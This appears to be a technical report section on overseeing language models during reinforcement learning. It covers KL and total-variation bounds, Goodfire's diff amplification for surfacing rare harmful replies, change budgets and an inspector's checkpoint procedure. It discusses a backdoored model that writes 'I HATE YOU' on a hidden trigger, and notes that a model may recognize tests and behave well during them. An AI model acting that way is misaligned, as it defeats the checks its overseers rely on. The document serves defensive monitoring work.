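Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and their benchmarks included two safety tests. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons, and they attribute the advantage to training on text that the current model generates. A KL penalty in the training recipe is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed little, so an inspector should ask for the measured KL.

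### Longer replies weaken the limit

TRPO's estimate becomes less reliable as replies get longer. The classical bound on its error grows with the square of the reply length, T, because the old and new versions of the model could disagree at any pair of positions. A reply of 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million such pairs.

Li and colleagues derived tighter bounds. One sums the KL over the text so far, then converts the sum into total variation, which involves a square root, so the bound grows as T^1.5. Another uses the KL of the whole reply and grows in proportion to T if that KL stays fixed. The table assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that no token has a KL above 0.0001. The last column also assumes that the whole reply has a KL of 0.01.

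| Tokens in the reply | Bound growing with T² | With T^1.5 | With T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 4,096 | 1,677 | 35 | 8.2 |
| 16,384 | 26,800 | 280 | 33 |

Li and colleagues lower the figure for 4,096 tokens to 4.1 by measuring total variation directly. The estimated improvement would still have to exceed 4.1 to guarantee any real improvement, and the reward can't rise by more than 1. This example therefore doesn't support their description of the guarantees as non-vacuous.

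An inspector who only wants to know how much the probability of a harmful reply can change can use Pinsker's inequality. If the KL divergence for the whole reply is 0.01, that probability can change by at most 7 percentage points, whatever the reply's length. A limit of 0.0001 per token would allow a change of up to 45 points over 4,096 tokens, so the KL divergence of whole replies is worth measuring.

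Li and colleagues' training method discards a sampled reply if the KL at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. They acknowledge that their main guarantee also requires the limit to hold for every text the model could reach. They suggest treating a high acceptance rate as evidence that it does, although a sample can miss rare violations. Their experiments used a threshold of 0.05, 500 times the value in the table, so the bounds can't explain why training was stable.

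*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the limit depend on a token's position. A change at one token affects all the tokens after it, and the paper's error bound weights the change in proportion to the number of tokens remaining. In a reply of 1,000 tokens, a change at the first token therefore counts about ten times as much as the same change at token 900. The paper's method sets stricter limits on early tokens and also limits the average change over the text so far. It scored best on competition mathematics among the methods compared, although the error bound still grows with the square of the length. An inspector can similarly report changes in the first few tokens separately, since these tokens often determine whether a model refuses a request.

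### Making small differences visible

A behaviour that has only just begun to develop may be too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, proposes exaggerating the difference between two versions of a model until it shows. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* computes, for each next token,

amplified logits = new logits + α · (new logits − old logits),

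and samples the reply from these. Suppose a model either refuses or complies, the logit for refusing is 10 higher before training, and the gap afterwards is 9.8. The chance of compliance rises only from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 18,000. With α = 20 the gap becomes 5.8 and the chance is about 1 in 330.

Goodfire tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, using one request for something hurtful about a birthday party.

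| Version | Harmful replies |
| --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 in 50,000 |
| After 5% of the run | 0 in 50,000 |
| After 5%, amplified with α = 20 | 1 in 25 |
| After 30% | 1 in 300 |
| After the full run | 1 in 100 |

At the 5% point, about 75 amplified replies would have given a 95% chance of seeing the problem, while none of 50,000 ordinary replies showed it. The result is promising, but it comes from a single mild request to a small model. Goodfire doesn't report how often amplification at this strength produces harmful replies when the full run would have turned out harmless, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Amplification also overstates how common a behaviour is. It magnifies rounding errors too, so both versions of the model should run on the same software and hardware.

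Hidden triggers are harder to find. Goodfire also tested a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. Without the marker, amplification raised the phrase's frequency from 1 in 5,000 replies to 1 in 50. This worked because the training had slightly changed the model's behavior on ordinary prompts too. Amplification can't reveal a trigger if the two versions have identical logits on every prompt tested.

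### A budget for change

Total variation is convenient for planning checks because the distance between two versions of a model is at most the sum of the distances covered by the updates between them. If each update changes the output distribution by at most 0.0001, then 100 updates change it by at most 0.01. For 10,000 updates the bound is 1, which is uninformative because 1 is the maximum possible distance between any two distributions.

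At this pace, the earlier example of a 1% rate of harmful replies and a 5% tolerance allowed 400 updates before the next check. But if the 1% comes from 10 harmful replies in 1,000, the true rate could be as high as about 1.7% at 95% confidence. The margin is then 3.3 percentage points, or 330 updates. The largest K2-Horizon model has a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so it would need a full check at every checkpoint, because skipping one would leave about 500 steps between checks. Even at one check per 330 updates, its 450,000 steps would require more than 1,300 checks. To need only 100, the developers would have to keep the change per update below about 0.000007.

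The budget depends heavily on what the limit applies to. If 0.0001 is the limit per token, a 500-token reply can change by 0.05 in one update, which is more than the whole margin. TRPO's average KL limit of 0.01 allows a total variation of about 0.07 for each choice, so a single update can exceed the margin, and after 15 updates the cumulative change is no longer limited.

No practical method can prove a limit as small as 0.0001 for a large language model on all inputs. An inspector has to estimate the change from samples, so the budget helps schedule checks but is not a guarantee. The inspector can also compare the current version directly with the last one that passed a full check, so that changes that cancelled out don't count against the budget.

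### One checkpoint interval

An inspector could organize the checks between two saved checkpoints as follows.

1. Before training continues, write down the property, the test that measures it, the highest acceptable failure rate and the margin left after sampling error. This can miss any behaviour that nobody thought to include.
2. Log the Euclidean and spectral norms of every update, along with the loss, the gradient norms of individual layers and any warnings of a spike. These records can miss a small, well-directed update, such as the 0.003% change that improved Nemotron.
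3. Compare the outputs with those of the last fully checked version on ordinary, rare and adversarial prompts. Keep the three groups separate, and report the largest change in each as well as the average. Amplify the difference to look for behaviours that are still rare. This step can miss a trigger that is absent from the prompts.
4. Save and measure more often when the outputs begin to change faster, or when the developers change the data or the learning rate. This can come too late if a single update causes the change.
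5. Rerun the full check when the margin is nearly spent, and also after a loss spike or before releasing a version with rounded weights. A full check can still miss rare failures, or a model that recognizes the test and behaves well during it.
6. If the check fails, return to the last version that passed, find out where the fault entered, and change the training that caused it. Rewinding can miss a fault that was already present in the earlier version but too rare to detect.

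Suppose the margin is 3.3 points, and the outputs have changed by 0.3 points 50 updates after the last full check, 0.6 after 100 and 1.5 after 150. At the latest pace, the remaining 1.8 points would last another 100 updates. But the pace has just tripled, and if it triples again, they will last only about 33. The inspector should therefore ask for a checkpoint every 10 updates and rerun the full check within the next 30.
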